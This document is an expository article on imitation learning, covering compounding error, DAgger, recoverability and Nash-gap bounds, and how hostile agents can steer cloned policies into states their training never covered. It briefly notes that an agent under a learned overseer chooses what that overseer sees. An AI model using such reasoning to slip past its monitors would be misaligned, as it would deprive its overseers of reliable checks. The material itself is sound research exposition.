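# Agents that deliberately steer other agents off their training distribution

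## Imitation, familiar states and hostile agents

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task by copying an expert, usually a person, rather than by trial and error or by being programmed by hand. It suits tasks that people do well but find hard to put into rules. Driving is a standard example. Engineers record many hours of careful driving, then train a program to map the camera images to what the drivers did with the wheel and pedals. Such a program can drive well on ordinary roads, where most moments resemble some moment in the recordings.

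Suppose a driver in the next lane swerves at the car to see what it will do. Good drivers rarely encounter this, so the recordings may contain no example of a driver avoiding it. The program must still output a steering angle, but nothing in its training makes that angle sensible. People do similar things to automated cars. Quartz's *I don't want to be their real-world mistake* reports that police warned an Arizona man in 2018 after he reportedly tried several times to run Waymo's self-driving vehicles off the road, once by driving at one head-on. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, mentions a series of videos of people jumping in front of autonomous cars to test them.

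The swerving driver is an example of a general problem. A learned agent is reliable in situations like those it was trained on, but other agents can create different situations just by acting in the same world.

### What a cloned policy learns

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each state, where a state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The rule may be deterministic or may give probabilities, written π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the term covers anything from a lookup table to an explicit search procedure.

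Running a policy produces a sequence of states, and the state distribution records how often each one occurs. For a task of T steps, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, take the probability of each state at every step and average over the T steps. Work on games with no fixed end often uses a discounted version instead,

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early steps count for more than late ones. A careful motorway driver's distribution puts nearly all its weight on keeping in lane and almost none on sitting sideways across the hard shoulder. A state that was absent or very rare in training is an off-distribution state.

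Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It takes a fixed set of pairs, each a state and the action the expert took there, and looks for the policy that best predicts the actions. A common measure of fit is the average of −log π(a | s) over the pairs, which is large when the policy gives a low probability to something the expert did. When the states are few enough to list, the best fit is a matter of counting. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, give it as

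π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times the state appears in the data and N(s, a) the number of times the expert answered it with action a. If the expert braked on nine of ten recorded visits, the clone brakes there with probability 0.9. Where N(s) is zero the formula has no value, and Freihaut and colleagues fill the gap by giving every action the same probability. A neural network fills it by extrapolating from states it has seen, often quite well. In neither case do the data contain anything that would correct a bad guess.

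Gammelli and colleagues define covariate shift as a mismatch between the data an agent meets in training and the data it meets in use. A cloned policy can cause this mismatch by itself. In an example from Spencer and colleagues, a car learns from human drivers how to approach a yellow light, and its inputs include its own previous action. Human drivers who are braking at one moment are nearly always braking at the next, so the clone learns to repeat its previous action. When it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes an input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking. This pattern, in which a mistake leads to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely, is called compounding error. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, warns that low error on recorded actions does not guarantee success once the policy is running, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the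 states the policy then meets.

One remedy is to use a queryable expert, who can tell the learner what to do in any state it reaches instead of only supplying recordings made beforehand. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) has such an expert label the states that the learner visits, then retrains the learner on the enlarged dataset. This is demanding for a human expert, who, as Spencer and colleagues note, may have to supply rapid control signals without feeling their effect on the machine.

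### Several agents in one world

In the yellow-light example, only the car's own actions matter. A Markov game models a world with several agents. At each step every agent picks an action, and the actions jointly determine the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states. When two cars merge, for instance, each chooses a speed, and the gap between them a second later depends on both speeds. A two-player Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a, b) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the players choose actions a and b.

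If one player's policy ν stays fixed, the other player faces an ordinary one-agent problem. Freihaut and colleagues write its transitions as

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

so that the fixed player has become part of the surroundings. This matters to both sides. A car that learned among polite drivers learned in a world whose workings include their politeness, and the recordings do not mark that as something which could change. An attacker can make use of the same step. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, assume a victim (the trained agent under attack) whose policy no longer changes, on the ground that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. The adversary, meaning the agent that acts so as to make the victim fail, can then treat the victim as scenery and learn by trial and error what beats it.

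A player's best response is the policy that earns the most against the other players' fixed policies. A driver in a hurry does best to go first against a car that always stops. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver as saying, "even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first."

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. For example, when everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left alone.

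Exploitability, also called the Nash gap, measures how far a set of policies is from a Nash equilibrium by how much players could gain by switching to a best response. For example, two people might play rock-paper-scissors for one point a game, with one mixing the three moves evenly and the other playing rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. The even player breaks even on average, but by always playing paper would win half the games and lose a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points a game. The pair's exploitability is therefore 0.25. Definitions differ slightly. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) uses the largest gain open to any one player, while Freihaut and colleagues, for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, in effect add the two players' gains together. Both measures are zero at a Nash equilibrium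 and positive elsewhere.

Gleave and colleagues restrict their attacks to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative game like driving. The Austin driver gains a few seconds by pulling out and delaying the automated car. The car stops to avoid a collision, which is presumably what its makers wanted, and a vehicle pulling out is a familiar situation. So a loss inflicted on a learned agent is not by itself evidence that another agent has led it off its training distribution.

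### Three ways into an unfamiliar state

Freihaut and colleagues write the probability of a whole run of play as a product. With π for the learner's policy, ν for the other agent's and d₀ for the distribution of starting states, it is

d₀(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) ν(bₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, bₜ).

Any of the factors can differ between training and use, for different reasons. The policy π is the expert's during recording but the learner's in use, and the learner's mistakes alone can take it to new states, as at the yellow light. A change in the world alters d₀ or P, as when the road ices over or the company ships the car to a city with trams, and no one need have intended any harm. Another agent's choice alters ν, as when the person in the next lane decides to drive differently while the car and the road stay the same.

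Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) measured a mild shift of this last sort in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. In 25,906 short scenes from Waymo's published driving data, they found 706 occasions on which a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 on which one cut in ahead of another human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the others. The difference persisted when they compared only cases with similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres), so speed does not explain it. They suggest that some drivers knowingly take advantage of a car that will not contest the gap, that others adjust without noticing to a car that brakes smoothly and reliably, or both. Gap measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a planner tuned on traffic between humans encounters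 situations at different frequencies from those it was tuned for. Cut-ins at under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%), so the shift is not simply towards danger.

Intention matters because an adversary, unlike ice, can search for the situations the car handles worst. It can try a hundred manoeuvres, keep the one that works and repeat it, so a state that occurs once in a million miles of ordinary traffic can occur every time the adversary is on the road. Even a carefully measured average over ordinary traffic therefore gives little idea of how the car will perform against an adversary. In practice, the causes can also combine. The adversary's swerve puts the car into an unfamiliar state, and the car's own errors may then compound over the following seconds.

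The hostile agent does all this without tampering with the victim's sensors. Much early work on attacks against learned policies assumed that the attacker could make small changes to the pixels of the image the policy receives. Gleave and colleagues dropped that assumption because attackers can rarely make such changes. Pedestrians and other drivers affect a car's camera image only by what they do in the street, and they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data but cannot rewrite a third party's orders.

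The distinction also affects the remedy. If someone doctors the image, the car is still in a familiar place and the right action has not changed, so the car needs to recognize the scene despite the alteration. When another driver swerves, the state really is different, and it is reasonable to ask a good driver what to do in it. The discussion below concerns failures of this second kind, which agents cause by acting in a shared world.

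### Two meanings of "training distribution"

An imitator's training distribution consists of the states the expert visited. The expert's skill is partly a handicap, because a driver who never drifts towards the kerb never demonstrates how to steer back.

Many of the agents that researchers have attacked learned without an expert, through self-play, which means repeatedly playing a game against copies or earlier versions of themselves and adjusting to the results. The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked learned in pairs, each against old versions of its opponent. Such an agent's training distribution consists of the states that this play produced, with their frequencies, including states that followed the agent's own mistakes. A cloned policy is trained on the expert's states but then acts in states that its own actions produce. This mismatch is therefore much smaller for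 a self-play agent, at least while its opponents resemble those in training. Self-play leaves out the states that no copy ever had an incentive to bring about.

Neither kind of learner has had its policy tested in states that training never reached. But a theorem about behaviour cloning assumes an expert whose actions define what is correct, and it bounds the learner's losses by its error on the expert's states. A program that learned the board game Go by self-play has no such expert, so its defeat by a strange opponent doesn't test the theorem, though it may look just like the failure the theorem describes. The remedy of asking the expert for the right move doesn't transfer directly either. The closest equivalent is to add the new opponent to the training games, which provides wins and losses but no advice about the right move. Applying results about one kind of learner to the other therefore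 requires showing which of the theorem's assumptions still hold.

### Explanation and cure

The theory of compounding error may not fully explain failures that another agent induces. The theory describes how a small mistake by the learner grows. In the case of the swerving driver, the learner may have made no mistake before the unfamiliar state arises, so the theory can at most account for what the car does next. Unfamiliarity alone may also not be enough to cause failure. Gleave and colleagues found that most of their victims coped with opponents that moved at random or not at all, although the victims had not trained against anything like them.

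Asking the expert does not always fix such failures. DAgger asks about the states the learner visits during training, which works when the learner will meet the same states later. An opponent can wait until training is over before steering the learner into unfamiliar states. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a routing app that learns to direct drivers from an earlier version of itself. Copying the old recommendations is enough if every driver obeys, but once a driver may ignore them, the designers need to know what the old version would have recommended in places where obedient drivers never went, for any departure a driver might find worthwhile. A learned overseer, a model that approves or rejects another agent's work, faces a similar problem because that agent chooses what the overseer sees. Someone then has to decide which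 of the states an opponent could reach to ask the expert about, and collect the answers. In some of those states, even the expert may have no good action left to recommend.

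## Theory of errors the learner causes itself

A clone can predict an expert's actions accurately and still fail at the task. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person playing. It predicted the person's steering almost as well on new recordings as on those it had trained on, so it had not merely memorized its data. A linear formula was adequate for the task, so the program was not too simple either. It still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of further recording fixed the problem.

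### From one mistake to εH²

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of such failures can grow with the square of the task's length. Let the horizon H be the number of steps in the task, and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. In a driving task, for example, each second off the road might have a cost of 1. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the clone's error rate on the expert's states, which is the probability, averaged over the H steps, that the clone picks a different action from the expert in a state the expert visited. The bound follows from considering the clone's first mistake.

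1. Start the clone and the expert in the same state, and let chance events fall the same way for both. As long as the clone picks the expert's actions, the two pass through the same states.
2. Write εₜ for the error rate at step t on the expert's states. A first mistake at step t happens in a state that the expert also reached, so its probability is at most εₜ. Over the whole task these probabilities add up to εH.
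3. After its first mistake the clone may be anywhere, and the data give no assurance about what it does there. Assume the worst, which is that every step from then on costs 1 where the expert would have paid nothing. There are H − t + 1 such steps.

Writing J(π) for the expected total cost of running policy π, with π̂ for the clone and π* for the expert, this gives

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ Σₜ εₜ (H − t + 1) ≤ εH².

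With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most one run in ten contains a mistake, and each such run adds at most 100 to the cost, so the average extra cost is at most 10. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the first bound. At 1,000 steps that bound reaches 1,000, the highest extra cost any policy could have, so it no longer guarantees anything.

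Some problems really do show this growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. It errs with probability ε when it has the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous prediction instead, one error can spoil the items that follow, and the expected number of mistakes is

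H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

For the same H and ε, that comes to about 4.7 mistakes.

In practice, the number of steps may overstate the danger. Bagnell recommends treating the horizon as a measure of how long a single mistake can keep causing harm. A motorway journey involves many thousands of steering decisions, but few of them affect the car's position an hour later.

### Recoverability

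Step 3 of the derivation treats every mistake as beyond repair. Many are not, and a good driver who finds the car close to the kerb simply steers back. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number u, the recoverability. Take any state s that the learner reaches and any action a, and let Q(s, a) be the expected cost from there on if the learner takes action a and the expert then finishes the task. The number u is a bound on what the wrong action adds:

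Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u.

If the worst possible turn of the wheel puts the car off the road for two steps before the expert steers it back into its lane, then u = 2.

Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεH,

where ε now stands for the error rate on the learner's own states. For the proof, imagine that the learner drives for the first t steps and the expert takes the wheel for the rest. Compare this with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two runs have the same driver at every step except step t, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the probability that the learner errs at that step. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end, one step at a time, turns the expert's run into the learner's. The H differences add up to at most uεH.

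With u = 2, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.2, compared with 10 under the earlier bound. The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong turn may ruin every remaining step, no matter how skilled the driver who takes over. Then u is as large as H, and the bound is again εH², or 10.

### DAgger

A low error rate on the learner's own states is hard to arrange because nobody knows those states until the policy is trained. Ross and Bagnell proposed one solution, forward training, which proceeds one step at a time. Engineers train a policy for the first step only, run it, hand control to the expert at the second step, and train another policy on what the expert does there. Each policy then acts on the same distribution of states it trained on. However, forward training needs a separate policy for every step, which rules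 it out for a long drive.

DAgger trains a single policy for all steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. They run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those states. The machine carries out the learner's action, and the expert's action goes only into the data.
4. The engineers add these pairs to everything collected so far and train the next policy on the whole set.
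5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the early rounds the engineers may let the expert control the machine at randomly chosen steps, because a poor policy spends much of its time in states that a better one will never enter. The guarantee holds only if the expert's average share of control falls to zero as the rounds go on.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. They collected one lap of data per round, about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds the DAgger policy never fell off. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and showed no recoveries. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against one, a position missing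 from its data. DAgger policies got into the same position in early rounds, but the expert supplied the action to take there, and later policies learned to get out.

### The no-regret argument

DAgger's guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, in which a player chooses a policy in each round and only then learns its loss. Regret is the difference between the player's average loss and the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A no-regret method's regret shrinks to zero as the rounds accumulate, even if an adversary picks how losses are assigned in each round.

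In DAgger, the loss in each round is the policy's error on the states it visited itself. Retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best over the past rounds, which is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex. If some single policy fits all the collected states with average error ε, the learners' average error on their own states approaches ε or less. At least one policy in the series must do as well as that average on the states it visits. The recoverability bound then limits that policy's extra cost to at most uεH, plus a remainder that does not grow with H. Ross and colleagues show that on the order of uH rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if each round supplies unlimited data.

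The argument shows that at least one of the policies DAgger trains is good, though not necessarily the last, provided that some policy can fit the expert's answers in all the states collected. According to Bagnell, either DAgger finds a policy that imitates well or the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve. Researchers have since adapted DAgger to games with several agents and to language models, but this guarantee is for one learner in one environment.

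### When the horizon penalty disappears

The εH² bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't account for how fast it falls as demonstrations accumulate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits a 2024 paper by Foster, Block and Misra with showing that cloning may avoid the horizon penalty if it minimizes log loss, the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs.

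Adding up −log π(a | s) along a recorded run gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose all of the expert's actions in that run, so minimizing it fits whole runs. Suppose the expert is deterministic and one of M candidate policies, each of which applies the same rule at every step. With n recorded runs, the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a new run is of order log(M)/n, whatever the length of the run. Multiplying this probability by the largest total penalty a run can incur bounds the expected damage. If failing the task carries a total penalty of 1, however long the task is, the bound does not depend on the horizon H. If every step can incur a penalty of 1, the bound grows in proportion to H rather than H².

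This is consistent with the older result. A longer run contains more labelled steps, so under these conditions ε falls roughly as 1/H, which cancels one factor of H. If the engineers instead fit a separate rule for every step, the number of candidates grows with the horizon and the penalty returns.

Spencer and colleagues had already divided imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and cloning works given enough data. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the learner cannot represent the policy exactly, but the expert has at least occasionally visited every state the learner will reach. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert did, its error rate on its own states is at most Cε. The learner can then use a simulator to find which recorded states to weight more heavily, without querying the expert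 again. In the hard regime, the learner reaches states that are not in the demonstrations, and it needs an expert it can query.

### When the penalty becomes exponential

The results so far measure how often the clone picks exactly the expert's action. That works when there are only a few possible moves, but a clone will almost never match a steering angle exactly, so it is nearly always wrong by this measure. For continuous actions, it is more useful to ask how far the clone's action is from the expert's and whether small deviations stay small.

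Simchowitz and colleagues studied apparently favourable conditions, in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially fast. They proved that in some problems of this kind, the error in use exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with H. This holds for every training method that learns only from the recordings and returns a smooth policy, even if the policy adds random noise that does not depend on the state. Exponential growth soon overtakes quadratic growth. An error of 0.001 that grows by a tenth at each step reaches about 14 after 100 steps and about 190,000 after 200.

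The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that cannot be distinguished using the learner's data. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, because both settle down on their own, but it would imitate either expert poorly. Any policy that imitates well must react to the state, and in one of the systems its reactions amplify small errors. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing produced larger errors than the learned policies at first and smaller ones later.

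A policy can avoid the theorem's conclusion by being non-smooth, by using more than the current state, or by having randomness that varies with the state. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method can rule out exponential error growth using ordinary expert recordings alone.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two remedies that roboticists already use. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out without checking the state in between. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback. A robot arm that receives target positions is often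 stable in this sense, because a fast low-level controller steers it to each target.

For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions during the expert's demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. This removes the exponential growth in error without repeatedly querying the expert. In a simulated running task, strong enough noise did about as well as iterative methods like DAgger. In a simulated humanoid task, DAgger could do worse than noise because its poor early policies led it to collect unhelpful states.

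### Why long action sequences help

One simple explanation of why action chunking helps is that it shortens the horizon. A robot that decides once every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They used policies that make as many decisions as an ordinary clone, one at every step, but base each decision on an observation from several steps earlier.

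Their theorems cover deterministic systems in which a deviation in the state or the action changes the next state by no more than the size of that deviation, and policies whose actions change by no more than the deviation in the state they observe. A deviation can still double at every step, because the state carries it forward and the policy's reaction adds as much again. The worst case for an ordinary clone is therefore of order 2^H · ε. If the policy reacts only to the state at the start of a ten-step chunk, each of the ten actions adds at most one more copy of the original deviation, so the deviation grows at most elevenfold over the chunk, compared with 1,024-fold if it doubled at every step. For chunks of k steps the bound is of order (k + 1)^(H/k) · ε, and the same bound holds for a policy with a delay of k steps. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunking limits compounding error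 mainly because it relies on earlier observations, which have had less time to drift from the expert's states.

Their experiments support this only partly. On a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunking policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. On a harder task, hanging a tool, the rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so delay accounted for about half of chunking's gain over single-step policies. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the rest to an averaging effect, because a chunking policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations.

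Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used a variant of DAgger to test more directly whether long action sequences help by limiting compounding error. If they do, reducing that error another way should make short sequences the better choice. Their simulated robot had to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. The policy saw two video frames and predicted 15 actions, of which the robot executed between 1 and 15 before looking again. Starting from 200 demonstrations, they ran three rounds of corrections. In each round they found failed attempts, marked when the expert should have stepped in, and added 40 corrections from such moments.

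The corrections barely changed which sequence length worked best. When the expert's actions depended only on what the policy could see, the results shifted slightly towards shorter sequences. When the expert also relied on hidden memory, for example by pausing for a set number of steps, the results did not shift noticeably. The type of expert mattered much more than the corrections. For policies trained on an expert without hidden memory, looking again after every action worked best, except with only 100 demonstrations. In that case, sequences of four actions worked best, which suggests that compounding error matters most when data are scarce.

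The correction test shows that a clone may fail repeatedly for reasons other than compounding error. A policy that sees only two frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing, so it may hover over the table leg indefinitely. Asking the expert does not help much in that case, because the right answer depends on something the learner cannot see. However, Zeng and colleagues ran the test on only one task, and Zhang and colleagues had found long sequences useful on another task even with an expert whose actions depended only on the visible state.

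### A world with fixed rules

All of this theory assumes that the environment responds to actions by fixed rules. The rules can involve chance and can include other agents with fixed policies, but they cannot change in order to hurt the learner. Each proof uses this assumption.

The derivation of the εH² bound assumes that the same action in the same state has the same consequences for the clone and the expert, so both visit the same states until the clone's first mistake. A driver who swerves only at automated cars violates this assumption, and the swerve can put even a perfect clone in a state where ε does not limit its errors. The cost of each step is still at most 1, so the only remaining guarantee is that the total cost of the task is at most H.

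The log-loss result relies on writing a run's probability as a product. Dividing the run's probability under the expert by its probability under the clone cancels the terms for the starting state and the environment, leaving only the terms for the two policies, so a clone that fits the expert's actions well also fits whole runs well. If another agent behaves differently towards the expert and the clone, its terms do not cancel.

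The recoverability proof compares runs in which the expert takes over at different moments, and it assumes that the environment responds to the expert in the same way in each. The value of u also depends on that response. Drifting towards the kerb does little harm if there is room to steer back, but if the driver alongside closes the gap, the same mistake may end in a crash, and u rises from 2 towards H.

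DAgger relies on no-regret methods, which tolerate an adversary who chooses how the learner is scored in every round, but only during training. The proof also needs the chosen policy to meet the same states in deployment as in training, and an opponent who waits until training is over can prevent that.

Simchowitz and colleagues also assume fixed dynamics, but their lower bound still holds when there is an opponent. An opponent who ignores the learner is part of a fixed environment, and the worst case over all opponents is at least as bad as that. The stability condition that Zhang and colleagues use gives some protection against hostile pushes, because it holds for every sequence of disturbances to the actions. While the expert is in control, small pushes lead to limited deviations even if an adversary times them. The condition does not cover an adversary who changes how the system responds.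 Also, noise around the expert's path gives the learner data about nearby states only.

Chunking and delay rely on the world not changing unexpectedly while the policy acts on old information. That risk is worth taking to reduce the learner's own errors, but when another driver swerves at the car deliberately, only the newest observation shows it. Zeng and colleagues report that leading robot systems execute up to a second of actions without looking again. A car that did the same would keep following the steering it chose before the other driver moved.

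## Theory of imitation when an opponent chooses the states

A clone's average loss is a sum over states. Each state contributes its frequency d(s) multiplied by e(s), the amount by which the clone's choice there falls short of the expert's:

L = Σₛ d(s) e(s).

Training keeps the clone's error e(s) small on average over the states in the recordings. In a world with fixed rules, only the clone's own mistakes can then change how often each state occurs, and the single-agent bounds limit the damage. An opponent can change these frequencies directly. If a clone is perfect except in one state, where its error is 1, and that state makes up one in a thousand of the recorded steps, its average error on the recordings is 0.001. An opponent who can produce that state at every step raises the average to 1, the clone's largest error in any state.

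If the opponent can make no state more than C times as common as it is in the recordings, the learner's average loss is at most C times its average loss on the recordings. C is the coverage coefficient, which papers in this field call concentrability. Spencer and colleagues used a similar ratio for a single agent, but theirs depended only on which states the learner's policy reached. With an opponent, the ratio also depends on what the opponent can do. If the opponent can reach a state that the recordings lack, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

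### A game with three states

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game to show how an opponent can defeat a clone that has copied its expert perfectly. In a simplified version, the opponent starts in state 1 and can either stay out, which leads to state 2 and scores 0 for both sides, or enter state 3. In state 3, the learner picks either a safe action, which wins 1 point from the opponent, or a risky action, which loses 3 points to it.

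The expert always plays safe, so an opponent who enters loses a point, and sensible opponents stay out. Recordings of their games therefore contain states 1 and 2 but never state 3. A clone trained on these recordings has zero error on them but no information about what to do in state 3. If it picks at random there, its expected score is ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1, so the opponent gains a point on average by entering. If it plays safe with probability p, its expected score is 4p − 3, so the opponent gains on average by entering whenever p is below three quarters.

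A better training method would not help. In a second version of the game, the payoffs of the two actions in state 3 are swapped. The expert swaps actions too, and opponents still avoid state 3, so the recordings are identical. A learner that plays the first action with probability p has an expected payoff of 4p − 3 in the original version and 1 − 4p in the swapped one. These add up to −2, so the learner loses at least one point on average in at least one version. More recordings would not change this, because none of them would include state 3.

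The clone makes its first mistake in the state the opponent has taken it to, so this loss does not come from compounding error. If play then stays in state 3 for the rest of an H-step game, the clone repeats the mistake H − 1 times and loses H − 1 points.

### Value gap and regret gap

Tang and colleagues separate two things that imitation might preserve. They consider a mediator, such as the routing app, that recommends an action to each agent in a group. Write J_i(σ) for what agent i earns on average when everyone follows mediator σ, and σ_E for the expert mediator that the learner copies. The value gap is the most that any agent loses from the change of mediator when everyone obeys:

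value gap = maxᵢ [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)].

Let J_i(σ, φ) be agent i's earnings when it follows its own rule φ while the others obey. The regret R(σ) is the most that any agent can gain by disobeying, which is the maximum of J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) over agents and rules. The regret gap, R(σ) − R(σ_E), is how much larger this maximum gain is under the learner than under the expert.

With a single agent the two gaps are equal. An agent that ignores its mediator earns the same whichever mediator it ignores, so the best it could earn cancels out of the regret gap and leaves the value gap. With several agents, a deviator's earnings depend on what the mediator tells the others, and the cancellation fails. Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

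J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ)] + [J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E)] + [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)].

The first bracket compares the learner with the expert in the states that the deviation brings about, which the recordings may not cover. The middle bracket is what the deviation would have gained under the expert, and the learner cannot affect it. The last bracket is agent i's value gap, which ordinary imitation reduces. In the three-state game, the opponent is agent i and the deviation is entering, so the brackets are 1 − (−1) = 2, −1 − 0 = −1 and 0, which add up to the opponent's profit of 1. Perfect imitation has reduced the value gap to zero but left the first bracket at 2.

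Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be of order H, the number of steps in the game, even when the learner visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the expert does. In their example, two players share the same payoffs, and the expert's recommendations lead them along a path that pays nothing. If player 1 disobeys at the start, the pair reach a new state, where the expert would recommend actions that return them to the unpaid path even if player 1 disobeys again. The learner has never seen this state and recommends other actions, so player 1 can disobey a second time and reach a path that pays 1 at each step. The expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is H − 2, or 98 in a game of 100 steps.

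Because the players share their payoffs, this disobedience makes both of them better off. The theorem shows that agents can have a strong reason to ignore a perfect copy, which matters to someone trying to coordinate them, but it does not show that anyone can harm the copy. Showing that requires a zero-sum game, such as the three-state game, where the learner loses whatever the opponent gains. A small regret gap also does not guarantee good results, because a learner can settle on a different equilibrium where nobody has a reason to deviate but everyone gets lower payoffs.

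Cloning does limit the regret gap if the expert visits every state with frequency at least β. The bound is then of order εuH/β, where u now limits how much a single step can matter when one agent deviates and the rest follow the expert. With u = 2, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the single-agent bound was 0.2, and a β of 0.01 raises it to 20. Tang and colleagues give an example in which cloning's regret gap reaches this bound, up to a constant factor. Since β cannot exceed one divided by the number of states, the guarantee is weak in any large game.

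Letting the learner practise does not remove the factor 1/β. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers possible rewards from the demonstrations and practises in the environment until its behaviour matches the expert's. With one agent, practice avoids the quadratic growth of errors because the learner sees where its mistakes lead. With several, practice among obedient agents seldom reaches the states that disobedience would produce, and Tang and colleagues prove the same εuH/β result for inverse reinforcement learning. They can remove the factor by giving more weight to recorded states that some deviation would make common, but every state must still appear in the recordings, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of states.

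### A bound for cloning in zero-sum games

In practice, recordings rarely include every state. Freihaut and colleagues show in a May 2025 paper that recordings only need to include the states that a profitable deviation would reach. They study zero-sum games in which both recorded players follow a Nash equilibrium, and they clone each player separately. The proof has four steps.

1. Split the Nash gap into one error for each clone. Each error compares the clone with the expert it replaces when both face the same opponent, namely the best response to the clone.
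2. Bound this error by the differences between the clone's and the expert's action probabilities, added up over the states that occur when that opponent plays the expert. Discounting and the size of the rewards contribute a factor of 2/(1 − γ).
3. Replace the frequencies of those states by their frequencies in the recordings, where two experts play each other. This multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio between the two frequencies.
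4. Use the fact that, on recorded states, the differences in action probabilities shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the number N of recorded runs grows.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

Nash gap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(S A log²(2S/δ) / N),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions open to the player with more of them, and C is the sum of the largest ratios for the two players. Halving the Nash gap takes four times as many recordings. If the opponent can make the critical states ten times more common than before, keeping the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many. States that no best response to the clones would reach can be missing altogether.

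### When knowing the rules does not help

A learner may know how the world responds to actions even in states where it has never watched the expert. For example, an engineer can work out where a car will go if it turns sharply left, even if no recorded driver did so. Such knowledge would solve the problem in the example from Tang and colleagues, because from the unfamiliar state the learner could find the recommendation that leads back to the familiar path and choose it, as the expert does.

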